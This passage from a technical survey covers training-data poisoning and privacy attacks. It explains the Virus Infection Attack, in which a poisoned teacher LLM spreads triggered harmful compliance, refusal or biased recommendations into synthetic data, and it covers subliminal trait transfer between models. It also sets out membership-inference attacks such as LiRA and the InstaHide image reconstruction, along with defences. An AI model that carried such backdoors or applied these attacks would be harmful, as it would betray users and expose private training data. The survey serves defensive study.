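Saha and colleagues found a defence that works if the engineer has enough clean images. They trained a new network to reproduce how the poisoned one rates the similarity between clean images. Those images do not contain the trigger, so this training does not teach the new network to respond to it. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as clean data, the defence cut the errors from 1,683 to 38 in a test with 1% poison, but clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 5% of the dataset, clean accuracy fell to 32.1%.

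### Synthetic text and the Virus Infection Attack

Developers often use one language model, the teacher, to write training data for another, the student. If the teacher learned from poisoned data, its answers could pass the poison to the student.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary poison rarely spreads this way. They trained Llama-3 models with eight billion parameters on data with 2% poison, then had them answer clean questions. The share of answers containing the poison was at most 1.1%, and usually far lower. (The text gives a limit of 0.1%, which several of the paper's own results exceed.)

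The poison is diluted because the attacker doesn't choose the questions. If a fraction $q$ of the questions concern the poisoned topic and the teacher gives the poisoned answer to a fraction $a$ of those, about $qa$ of all answers are poisoned. In the collections that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of questions were relevant, so even if the teacher always gave the poisoned answer to those, at most 0.24% of its answers would be poisoned. Adding more poison of the same kind to the teacher's data can raise $a$ but not $q$.

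The Virus Infection Attack (VIA) avoids this limit by placing the attacker's text inside otherwise ordinary answers on unrelated topics. The teacher learns to insert the text almost anywhere, so it can appear even in answers to clean questions. The table shows the results, in percentages, at the same 2% poisoning rate. "Teacher" is the attack success rate on the teacher, and "answers" is the share of its synthetic answers that contain the poison.

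| Attacker's aim | Ordinary, teacher | Ordinary, answers | VIA, teacher | VIA, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False value for the constant e | 100.0 | 0.2 | 94.7 | 62.4 |
| Always recommend one company | 5.3 | 0.1 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Refuse when a trigger appears | 100.0 | 0.02 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| Obey harmful requests with a trigger | 85.9 | 0.05 | 89.9 | 64.5 |

Liang and colleagues report that student models trained on these answers became about as vulnerable as their teachers. They also trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's output. Ordinary poison lost most of its effect after the first generation, while VIA's effect stayed stable or grew.

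The test conditions helped the attack because the clean questions came from the same collections as the poisoned training data, though from different parts of them. Liang and colleagues also repeated most experiments too few times to report error bars.

Counting repeated sentences should reveal this form of the attack. The attacker's text had only three wordings for each of the first two aims, so the same few sentences would appear in more than half of the synthetic answers. A less obvious version uses a language model to blend the text into its surroundings, which lowered the share of poisoned answers to between 14% and 58% in the tests without triggers. Counting might still catch this version, unless the attacker also varied the wording.

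### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through output that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one example described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and answered with cat puns.

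No attacker is necessary. A developer who uses a flawed model to write harmless-looking exercises could pass on its flaws by accident.

The main explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. Suppose training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step of size $a$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

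$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx a\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx a\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, whatever the input is about. If $\Delta$ came from one small gradient step that strengthened a preference for cats, the student's step strengthens it too, unless the product is zero. This argument fails if the models start from different parameters, because the same change can then have unrelated effects in each. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, and in their experiments traits generally didn't pass between models with different starting parameters.

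The derivation covers one small training step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. In the cat experiment, the trait came from an instruction, so the teacher's parameters were the same as the student's. Training would have to change the student's parameters in a way that imitates the instruction's effect, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that it will.

Replications from 2026 suggest that subliminal learning often doesn't generalize. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B. It confirmed the effect, including on a task without numbers, but found it stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one of the three models. The replication could not directly repeat the original study's main experiments because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1, which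 is no longer available.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) trained student models on 10,000 examples for ten epochs and picked the learning rate that changed their behaviour most. Two Llama-3 students still barely changed. A search method called SALVE approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from the data, even when the student had not picked up the teacher's trait.

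*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer of traits to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The paper also reports that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) changes. The effect is real but fragile, and none of these results shows that developers using ordinary synthetic data should expect it to be strong.

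### Countermeasures

Filtering works best when poisoned text stands out from the text around it. Liang and colleagues tested a filter that flags abrupt changes in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected text is to a language model. It caught 87.2% of the poisoned examples when the attacker's text appeared at random points, but only 29.2% when the attacker chose the points and blended the text in. It also flagged 13.6% of clean examples. If 2% of the training data were poisoned with blended text, only about one in 24 flagged examples would be poisoned.

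For back-translation, an engineer could filter out sentence pairs in which English words have no counterpart in the German. Wang and colleagues used a similar check to choose their poisoned sentences, but did not test this filter as a defence. It would also remove many clean pairs, because translations often drop words. For subliminal learning, searching the data for explicit mentions of the trait finds nothing, but SALVE's results suggest that searching for hidden instructions could work, at least when the teacher model got its trait from a prompt.

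Provenance records help engineers trace a problem after someone finds it, but they don't detect problems by themselves. If engineers store the source item and the generating model for every synthetic example, they can find every version of a poisoned sentence or all the output of a flawed teacher model. Without such records, deleting the 100 poisoned sources in the earlier example could leave hundreds of altered copies in the training set.

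Keeping original data in the training set dilutes the poison, but this can be a weak defence. Wang and colleagues repeated the real translation pairs so that they made up more of the training set. In the larger experiment, repeating them eight times would cut the share of poison from about 0.01% to 0.002%, yet the attack they checked still succeeded 43% of the time. In the smaller experiment, enough repetition gave partial protection but lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. They attribute most of that drop to a mismatch in subject matter, since the real pairs came from talks and the test sentences from news. For VIA, replacing half of the synthetic answers with clean originals would lower a 60% share of poison only to 30%.

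Using trusted data last may work better than mixing it in throughout. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* found that poisoning a system's early training was ineffective if engineers later fine-tuned the system on clean sentence pairs.

Choosing a teacher from a different model family should reduce subliminal learning, because the student no longer starts from the teacher's parameters. It offers no obvious protection against VIA, which puts the poison in plain text that any student can learn.

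## Augmentation and membership inference

Augmentation usually makes membership inference harder, but it protects less than early tests suggested. Many early attacks queried the model only with the original image. A model trained on flipped and shifted copies has also fitted those copies, so an attacker can query it with them too. On CIFAR-10, this raised attack accuracy against one network from 61.9% to 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%. In broader comparisons, models trained with augmentation still leaked less than models trained without it.

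### Why augmentation can both protect and expose

The simplest membership attack guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an image correctly. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, trained four kinds of network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. The networks' average accuracy was 100% on the training images and 69.3% on the test images. For these figures, the formula gives an attack accuracy of about 65%, which is what the attack achieved. Flips and crops raised test accuracy to 84.1%, which would have lowered the attack's accuracy to 58% even if training accuracy had stayed at 100%.

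Augmentation protects members by narrowing the gap in loss between training and test images. But training also lowers the loss on transformed copies of each member and never trains on copies of non-members, so the gap can persist on the copies even when it shrinks on the original images.

### An attack with augmented queries

An attacker with one image and access to the model's predictions can exploit the copies as follows:

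1. Produce variants. The attacker applies the transformations that the engineer probably used, such as a flip and a few small shifts.
2. Query. The attacker submits every variant and records the model's confidence in the correct class, or only the predicted label if the model returns nothing else.
3. Combine. The attacker turns the answers into one score, for example the mean loss.
4. Compare. The attacker trains a shadow model, an imitation of the target on similar data with the same augmentation. Because the attacker knows the shadow model's training set, they can see which scores members and non-members typically get and choose a threshold.

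In this invented example, a network was trained with flips and small shifts, and the attacker has two cat photographs, A and B. Only A was in the training set. The table gives the probability that the network assigns to "cat".

| Version | A (member) | B (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Shifted left | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Shifted right | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Mirrored | 0.97 | 0.91 |
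| Mirrored and shifted | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Mean loss | 0.04 | 0.30 |

No threshold on the loss of the original images can separate A from B, but the mean loss separates them easily. If only 1% of the shadow model's non-members have a mean loss below 0.05, the attacker can use that threshold to call A a member with a false positive rate of about 1%. If the network labels the right-shifted B "dog", even an attacker who sees only labels has some evidence, because A gets five correct labels and B gets four.

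Yu and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, treat membership inference as classifying a whole set of variants. An idealised model of training shows why the mean loss is a natural score. Suppose that training ends at parameters $\theta$ with a probability that falls exponentially as the total training loss rises. Adding an image $x$ with $k$ variants to the training set then multiplies the probability of $\theta$, apart from a normalising constant, by

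$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell\big(f_\theta(T_j(x)),\, y\big)\Big)$$

where $\tau$ sets how random training is. The evidence that $x$ was a member therefore depends on the sum of the losses over its variants, and the loss on the original is at most one term in that sum.

### Four studies with different answers

Yu and colleagues' attack was 70.1% accurate against a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier attack. With some kinds of augmentation, it did better than earlier attacks did on models trained without augmentation. They conclude that earlier work may have greatly underestimated the risk. The comparison with unaugmented models doesn't show that augmentation increases the risk, because both the attack and the model differ. In their tests, attack success fell as the number of variants per image grew.

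In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) claim that augmentation can worsen leakage. Their attack records whether the model correctly labels each rotated or shifted copy of an example, then feeds the results to a small classifier tuned on a shadow model. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2021) similarly rely on a member's label changing less often than a non-member's under small random perturbations.

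In their main augmentation test, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and shifted copies of them. As the maximum shift grew from zero to five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and attacks based on confidence or on distance to the decision boundary became weaker. However, an attack that queries the network with shifted copies of an image became stronger. At five pixels, it was more accurate than the confidence attack on the network trained without augmentation. A network can therefore generalise better and still leak more about its training data to an attacker who uses shifted copies.

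Hiding the confidence scores doesn't stop an attacker who uses only predicted labels. MemGuard, a defence that alters the scores but never the predicted label, reduced the accuracy of a confidence-based attack on a dataset of shopping records from 86.1% to 50%. An attack that used only the model's predicted labels for randomly altered records stayed at 87.4%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compare this failure to gradient masking, in which a defence blocks the usual attack without removing the weakness.

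He and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation. They tested six image datasets with 10,000 training images each. Their augmented attack queries ten flipped and cropped views, keeps the three highest class probabilities from each, and gives the resulting 30 numbers to a small neural network. These are the average CIFAR-10 results, as percentages:

| Augmentation in training | Test accuracy | Best standard attack | Top-three attack, one query | Top-three attack, ten queries |
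|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 82.8 | | |
| Flips and crops | 84.1 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| RandAugment | 85.2 | 59.9 | 56.0 | 56.9 |

The extra queries recover only a few points of attack accuracy, while augmentation removes about 15 to 23. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, where the top-three attack was 97.5% accurate without augmentation. With ten queries, it reached 89.3% against flips and crops and 71.0% against RandAugment. The RandAugment figures probably overstate the defence, because the attacker queried only flipped and cropped views and might recover more by also applying RandAugment's operations.

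Kaya and Dumitras (2021), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, compared seven kinds of augmentation with differential privacy on three image tasks, using two existing attacks. They conclude that augmentation chosen to raise accuracy does not mitigate the risk, and that real protection reduces accuracy. Their conference slides make a softer claim, that no mechanism tuned for accuracy cut the risk by more than half, though a cut of that size would still be useful. High-intensity augmentation cut the risk by 85% to 100% but lowered accuracy by up to 25%.

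Kaya and Dumitras also compared how different mechanisms change the ranking of examples by loss, and found that intense augmentation changes it in a similar way to stopping training early. An engineer who sees strong protection from augmentation should therefore check whether training for fewer epochs would give the same protection with less computation.

Label smoothing is supposed to reduce overfitting, but it consistently increased the risk of membership inference in one study. He and colleagues found the same on almost all of their datasets. On CIFAR-100, it raised the best attack's accuracy from 97.6% to 98.8%. Their explanation is that label smoothing trains the network to spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, and the network does this more precisely for members than for non-members. An attacker who sees all the class probabilities can use that difference even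 if the top probability reveals nothing. Mixup and CutMix may carry the same risk because they also use soft labels, but they change the images too, so this result doesn't settle the question.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the conflict comes from what each study compares, and the results can both be true. Like Yu and colleagues, He and colleagues find that a better attack reveals more leakage in an augmented model. But they also find that an augmented model under the better attack leaks less than a model trained without augmentation.

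Choquette-Choo and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile, but their training set-up probably explains much of it. They had a quarter as many training images as He and colleagues, and every epoch included every shifted copy, so with a five-pixel shift the network trained on 21 versions of each image per epoch. They chose this design to show the most an attacker could gain when the queries exactly match the training copies. Ordinary training draws copies at random. With 162 possible versions and 200 epochs, as in DeVries and Taylor's pipeline, a network trains on each version of an image only about once.

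Choquette-Choo and colleagues also used an existing high-accuracy pipeline with random flips, shifts and Cutout, and attacked each image with 1,000 random variants. Their attack again matched or beat the confidence attack on the augmented models. But this experiment can't isolate the effect of augmentation, because they switched weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) on and off together with the augmentations. Training accuracy also rose more than test accuracy, which improved even the simple correct-or-incorrect attack.

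Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attack worked best when the attacker correctly guessed the size of the shifts used in training. They consider a correct guess realistic because engineers tend to use the same settings for a given kind of image. An attacker facing an undisclosed or unusual pipeline would have to try several guesses for the attack to work.

### LiRA and confident guesses

The figures so far from Yu, Choquette-Choo and He and their colleagues are average accuracies, which can hide whether an attack identifies any members with confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found that a simple threshold on the loss was 60% accurate against their CIFAR-10 model. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its "member" guesses should be most reliable, only 48% of those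 guesses were right.

Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, compares an image with itself instead of with other images. Some pictures are easy, so even models that never trained on them give a low loss. For each target image, LiRA works like this:

1. Train many shadow models, usually 256, half of them with the target image and half without.
2. Query each one and convert its confidence $p$ in the correct class to $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a normal distribution.
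3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the image and another to the rest.
4. Query the target model and compute how much more likely its value is under the "in" distribution than under the "out" distribution.

$$\Lambda = \frac{p\big(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)\big)}{p\big(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)\big)}$$

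One set of shadow models can serve for every image in a dataset. An offline version of the attack takes less compute and, as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) explains, doesn't need the "in" distribution. It tests only whether the model's confidence is surprisingly high for a non-member.

LiRA uses augmented queries by fitting its distributions to several variants at once. The original of photograph A has a confidence of 0.97, or $\phi \approx 3.48$. If shadow models average 3.6 with A in their training set and 3.2 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is about 1.05, which is almost no evidence that A was in the training set. The copy shifted right has $\phi \approx 2.94$. If the shadow models average 3.0 and 0.5 on this copy, with the same standard deviation, the ratio is about 106. LiRA treats the variants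 as independent and multiplies the ratios, giving about 111.

Carlini and colleagues measured the gain on CIFAR-10 models trained with flips and shifts. The table gives the percentage of members identified at two false positive rates.

| Queries per image | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 (with mirror image) | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 18 (mirror images and shifts) | 8.4 | 2.2 |
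| 162 (all versions) | 8.4 | 2.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from a single extra query. This is what one would expect if the answers for different variants are strongly related. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the mean of $k$ scores has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, two queries reduce the variance by 25%, 18 reduce it by 47%, and all 162 reduce it by just under 50%.

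The same work probably has the best early evidence on whether augmentation protects members. Carlini and colleagues trained networks with no augmentation, mirroring, mirroring and shifts, or mirroring, shifts and Cutout. They then attacked each network using shadow models and queries based on each of the four options. Guessing the augmentation correctly helped the attacker more than guessing the architecture or optimiser correctly. Still, networks trained with stronger augmentation were harder to attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the protection isn't just a result of averaging over all images or using a weak attack.

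Augmentation doesn't guarantee protection for every image. Unusual images leak the most, and mislabelled ones are especially easy to identify as training data. The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor guide to a model's vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues found two models with the same gap, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. Across their CIFAR-10 models, more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable, so good test accuracy doesn't mean that a model is private.

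### A retest with stronger regularisation

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) that earlier tests exaggerated LiRA's success. They kept the attacker strong, with 256 shadow models and data like the target's, but trained the target models to overfit less. The standard CIFAR models already used flips, crops and Cutout. The new ones used flips, crops, rotations, colour changes and CutMix, plus dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) and stronger weight decay.

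This combination significantly weakened LiRA without making the models less useful. Starting from a network already trained on a larger dataset weakened it further and raised accuracy. The experiment tested several measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from augmentation, which wasn't used on the shopping records. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Kaya and Dumitras's finding that protection reduces accuracy.

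Jebreel and colleagues also changed how they judged the attack. Earlier evaluations often chose the threshold using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. They also assumed that half of the candidates were members, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be if members were rarer. Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, nearly 99% of the attacker's "member" answers would be right if half of the candidates were members, 90% if one in ten were, and 46% if one in a hundred were. Thresholds set with shadow models can also miss the intended false positive rate. If the actual rate were 0.5%, and the attack still found 8.4% of members, only 65% of the answers would be right with one member in ten.

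Jebreel and colleagues found that the set of images LiRA flags at a very low false positive rate changes considerably when they retrain with different random choices. The ranking of images by likelihood ratio is more stable. A single attack run is therefore a poor way to find the few records that need protection, but this instability doesn't protect someone whom a particular run correctly identifies.

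Newer attacks such as RMIA need fewer shadow models, but according to Jebreel et al., they don't outperform LiRA when the attacker can train more than 128. Engineers who can't train that many can use the ratio of test loss to training loss as a warning sign, since it takes little compute and was strongly related to LiRA's success. He et al. recommend a similar check, which compares the distributions of the model's uncertainty on members and non-members. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the success of one attack was 0.99, compared with 0.76 for the accuracy gap.

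### Text and paraphrases

Evidence from image models applies only loosely to language models. An attacker can list all 162 flips and shifts of a CIFAR-10 picture, but a sentence has far more paraphrases, so the attacker has a harder time guessing which ones the model trained on. A paraphrase may also keep a private fact while changing every word around it. Training on ten versions of "Anna has diabetes" might make the original sentence harder to detect but the fact easier to extract.

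*How Does Data Augmentation Affect Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, a short student-style report from the University of Toronto, found that augmentation made both image and text classifiers more resistant to membership inference. This is weak evidence that the same holds for generative language models, which memorise and reveal text differently. Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to attack a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 epochs on half a million Wikipedia sentences. They identified 1.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the experiment didn't involve paraphrases.

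### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also fits the model to a neighbourhood around each training image, and it can increase membership leakage. Song and colleagues reported this in 2019 and attributed it mainly to a wider gap between training and test performance. Choquette-Choo and colleagues see a parallel with their own result, since in both cases the model learns to give stable predictions around its training examples.

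Robust overfitting plausibly makes membership inference easier. In Rice and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy kept improving on training images while it fell to 48.6% on test images. Suppose it had reached 90% on the training images. An attacker who perturbed each candidate image and guessed "member" whenever the network still classified it correctly would be right about 71% of the time. If training accuracy had been 65% when test accuracy was at its earlier peak of 56.8%, the same attack would have been right only 54% of the time. The training figures are invented, but they illustrate why early stopping should reduce leakage as well as improve robustness.

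CutMix combined with weight averaging, and training on large sets of generated images, should also reduce membership leakage because they reduce robust overfitting, but only a membership attack on the trained network can confirm this. A narrower gap between training and test performance does not prove privacy, as Carlini and colleagues showed with pairs of models. Among defences commonly used in training, only differential privacy, for example through DP-SGD, bounds the leakage from every example.

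## Augmentation in private and collaborative training

DP-SGD limits what a trained model can reveal about any one training example, but it usually lowers accuracy substantially. Augmentation can recover some of that accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee if the program averages the gradients of several versions of an image before clipping them. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. Augmentation has worked much less well as a substitute for the guarantee. Attackers recovered recognisable images from InstaHide, a scheme that hides private images by mixing them, and stronger attacks weakened the protection provided by transformations meant to hide images in collaborative training.

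### One DP-SGD step

Suppose that each person contributes one image. With $g_i$ as the gradient of the loss on image $i$, one step on a batch of $B$ images is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \frac{\sigma C}{B}\,\xi\right], \qquad \mathrm{clip}_C(g) = g\cdot\min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than $C$, so adding or removing one person changes the sum of the clipped gradients by a vector no longer than $C$. The noise on that sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ in every direction. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained one CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 3$, so the most that any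 image could contribute to a step was a third of the noise's standard deviation.

Each step still reveals a little about the training data, and an algorithm called a privacy accountant tracks the total. That network took 2,468 steps with batches of 4,096 images, for a total of $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. More noise per step would have allowed more steps. But for a given privacy budget and noise level, the number of steps is fixed, so anything that slows learning lowers the final accuracy.

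### Why ordinary augmentation fits badly

If an engineer saves 16 versions of each person's image and treats them as separate examples, removing one person removes 16 examples. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for each example then weakens to $\varepsilon = 8$ for each person, and $\delta$ grows too. The same problem arises if the program generates the 16 versions during training but clips each version's gradient to norm $C$ separately before summing. One person can then change the sum by up to $16C$, so keeping the original guarantee requires 16 times as much noise.

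Using one randomly augmented version of each image per step, as ordinary training does, adds no privacy loss. But De and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on both training and validation images. They believe that random transformations make the gradient more variable, so the network needs more steps than the privacy budget allows.

### Averaging before clipping

De and colleagues' solution is to compute the gradients $g_{i,1}, \dots, g_{i,K}$ of $K$ random versions of the same image, average them, and clip the average:

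$$\mathrm{clip}_C\!\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_{i,j}\Big)$$

The result is never longer than $C$, whatever the $K$ gradients are. Each person still contributes one vector to the sum, so the original privacy guarantee holds without extra noise.

For example, let $C = 1$ and suppose two versions of an image have gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. Their average, $(2, 1.5)$, has length 2.5, and clipping shortens it to $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has length 1. Clipping the two gradients separately and then adding them gives about $(1.40, 1.21)$, which has length of about 1.85.

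Clipping each gradient before averaging would also keep the contribution within $C$, but the average could be much shorter than $C$. If 16 long gradients were mutually perpendicular, the average of the clipped gradients would have a length of only $C/4$. Averaging before clipping could give a length of $C$ with the same amount of added noise.

On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, averaging gradients over 16 flipped and cropped versions of each image raised the validation accuracy of a WideResNet-40-4 from 71.2% to 78.4%. With weight averaging, larger batches and 32 versions per image, the network reached 81.4% on the test set, compared with an earlier record of 71.7%. The same architecture gets over 95% when trained without privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the network reached only 56.4%, below the 60.3% achieved by an older method that used handcrafted image features.

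The guarantee covers single images, so someone who contributes ten photographs gets weaker protection. The stated $\varepsilon$ also leaves out the privacy loss from tuning the settings on the same data. In addition, the privacy accounting assumes that each batch is sampled at random, but the code shuffles the dataset and works through it in order.

De and colleagues also attacked their own code to look for mistakes. They trained about a million small networks on handwritten digits, half of them with one extra image, and tried to tell the two groups apart. The attack never did better than the privacy guarantee allows. Most of these tests used no augmentation, but using 16 augmented versions of each image in one test hardly changed the result.

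The method takes a great deal of computation. The 81.4% run made 2,000 updates, each using 32 versions of 16,384 images, and so computed about a billion gradients, compared with ten million in an ordinary 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run. DP-SGD is also slower per update because it needs a separate gradient for each image. De and colleagues measured a ninefold slowdown on a ResNet-50 variant.

Pre-training on public images can help much more than augmentation. A network pre-trained on ImageNet reached almost 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$. De and colleagues' best ImageNet result, 86.7% at $\varepsilon = 8$, came from a network pre-trained on four billion images and then trained privately without augmentation. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the pre-training images, which may be sensitive.

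### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress without pre-training has been slow since then. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) compares published results, and the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy it lists without extra data is 82.5% at $\varepsilon = 8$, from a method that adds a normalisation layer to De and colleagues' techniques.

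In a retest of 11 recent methods for private training, all 11 gave results consistent with the original papers in the original settings, but only seven fully delivered their claimed improvements on other datasets or networks. The noise in DP-SGD makes results vary more from run to run, so one lucky run can appear to set a new record. Confirming a small gain from a new augmentation therefore takes several runs and more than one dataset.

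On ImageNet without pre-training, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports an accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ that is higher than De and colleagues' 32.4% but slightly lower than another group's 39.2%. Augmentation has also helped in private contrastive learning. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) found that even one augmented view per negative example (a record that the network learns to keep apart from the current one) improved matching between images and text, and that the type of augmentation made little difference.

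*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.17% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 4$, well above the 73.5% that De and colleagues reached at the same $\varepsilon$. The two figures aren't comparable, because Rao and colleagues protect only the images and treat the labels as public. Their method also needs independent scrutiny. It randomises the network's output probabilities, but the gradient also depends on the image through the earlier layers, and it isn't obvious that noise at the output hides that dependence.

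### Mixup across people

Mixup invalidates the usual privacy accounting because it puts one person's image into another person's example. Suppose a batch contains Anna's image, Ben's image and a blend of the two. Anna's image affects both her own gradient and the gradient of the blend. Clipping limits each gradient to length $C$, so removing Anna can change the sum by $2C$, and the same privacy guarantee needs twice the noise. Batch normalisation causes a similar problem because each image's activations depend on the rest of the batch, so De and colleagues replaced it with a method that normalises each image separately.

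Mixup may help enough to justify the extra noise. *DP-Mix* (Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$ by grouping the images in pairs and clipping one gradient per pair. One person's data can also change the sum of these clipped gradients by $2C$. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Augmentation | One gradient per image | One gradient per pair |
|---|---|---|
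| None | 72.5 | 49.7 |
| Mixup | | 50.1 |
| Flips and crops, averaged | 78.7 | 52.8 |

Clipping by pairs costs more than 20 points, and mixup recovers less than half a point of that.

DP-Mix instead blends only versions of the same image. It makes 16 flipped and cropped versions, blends random pairs of them, averages the gradients of all the versions and blends, and clips the average to a norm of at most $C$. Nobody else's image is involved, so one person's contribution stays within $C$. Two versions of a cat picture have the same label, so their blend is also labelled "cat". DP-Mix therefore loses ordinary mixup's soft labels and blends between classes.

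It improved on De and colleagues' method by 0.3 to 1.7 points in training from scratch on three datasets, though the smallest gains are within the variation between runs. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the larger gains, since doubling the number of ordinary versions from 16 to 32 brought no improvement.

A second variant adds pictures from a text-to-image model, which Bao and colleagues prompted with the name of each class. The model never saw the private images, so its pictures use none of the privacy budget. These are the accuracies of a pre-trained vision transformer at $\varepsilon = 1$, with only its last layer trained privately:

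| Dataset | Flips and crops | DP-Mix | DP-Mix with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.3 | 94.3 | 92.6 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 80.4 | 81.2 | 89.7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 72.2 | 72.5 | 83.2 |

Generated pictures raise accuracy a lot on pets and everyday objects but lower it on satellite images, probably because the generator's satellite pictures look least like the real ones. Accuracy also depends on when the network trains on the generated pictures. On Caltech-256 at $\varepsilon = 2$, training on them before the private stage gave 81.5%, while mixing them in during that stage gave 91.8%.

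### InstaHide

*InstaHide* (2020) proposed using augmentation itself to let several owners train a network on their images without revealing them. Each owner blends a private image with other images, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. The network trains on these encoded images instead of the originals.

If pixel values are centred on zero, an equal blend of 0.6 and -0.2 gives 0.2, and the random sign flip produces either 0.2 or -0.2. InstaHide draws new signs for every blend, and the paper calls them a one-time secret key. The paper reports several unsuccessful attacks, and the team released a challenge to encourage further attacks. According to *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (2020), the challenge contained 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, with two private and four public images in each blend.

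About a month later, Carlini, who also led the work on LiRA, and his colleagues published an attack in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). It works in three steps:

1. Remove the signs. The attacker takes the absolute value of every pixel. In the example, the result is 0.2 whichever way the sign went.
2. Group the encodings. A neural network learns to recognise when two encodings contain the same original image, so the attacker can work out which originals went into each one.
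3. Recover the images. Each encoding gives an equation for the unknown pixels, and the attacker uses gradient descent to find images that fit all the equations.

The equations don't determine the originals exactly, but the recovered pictures look very similar to them. The attack worked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the challenge. The encoding scheme is vulnerable because it reuses private images. Although the signs change every time, each private image in the challenge appears in 100 encodings on average.

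An early result cited in *InstaHide's Sample Complexity* shows that a number of encodings proportional to $n^{4/3}$ is enough for an attack on $n$ private images when each encoding blends two of them. Ten times as many private images would therefore require at most about 22 times as many encodings. The paper then lowers this bound.

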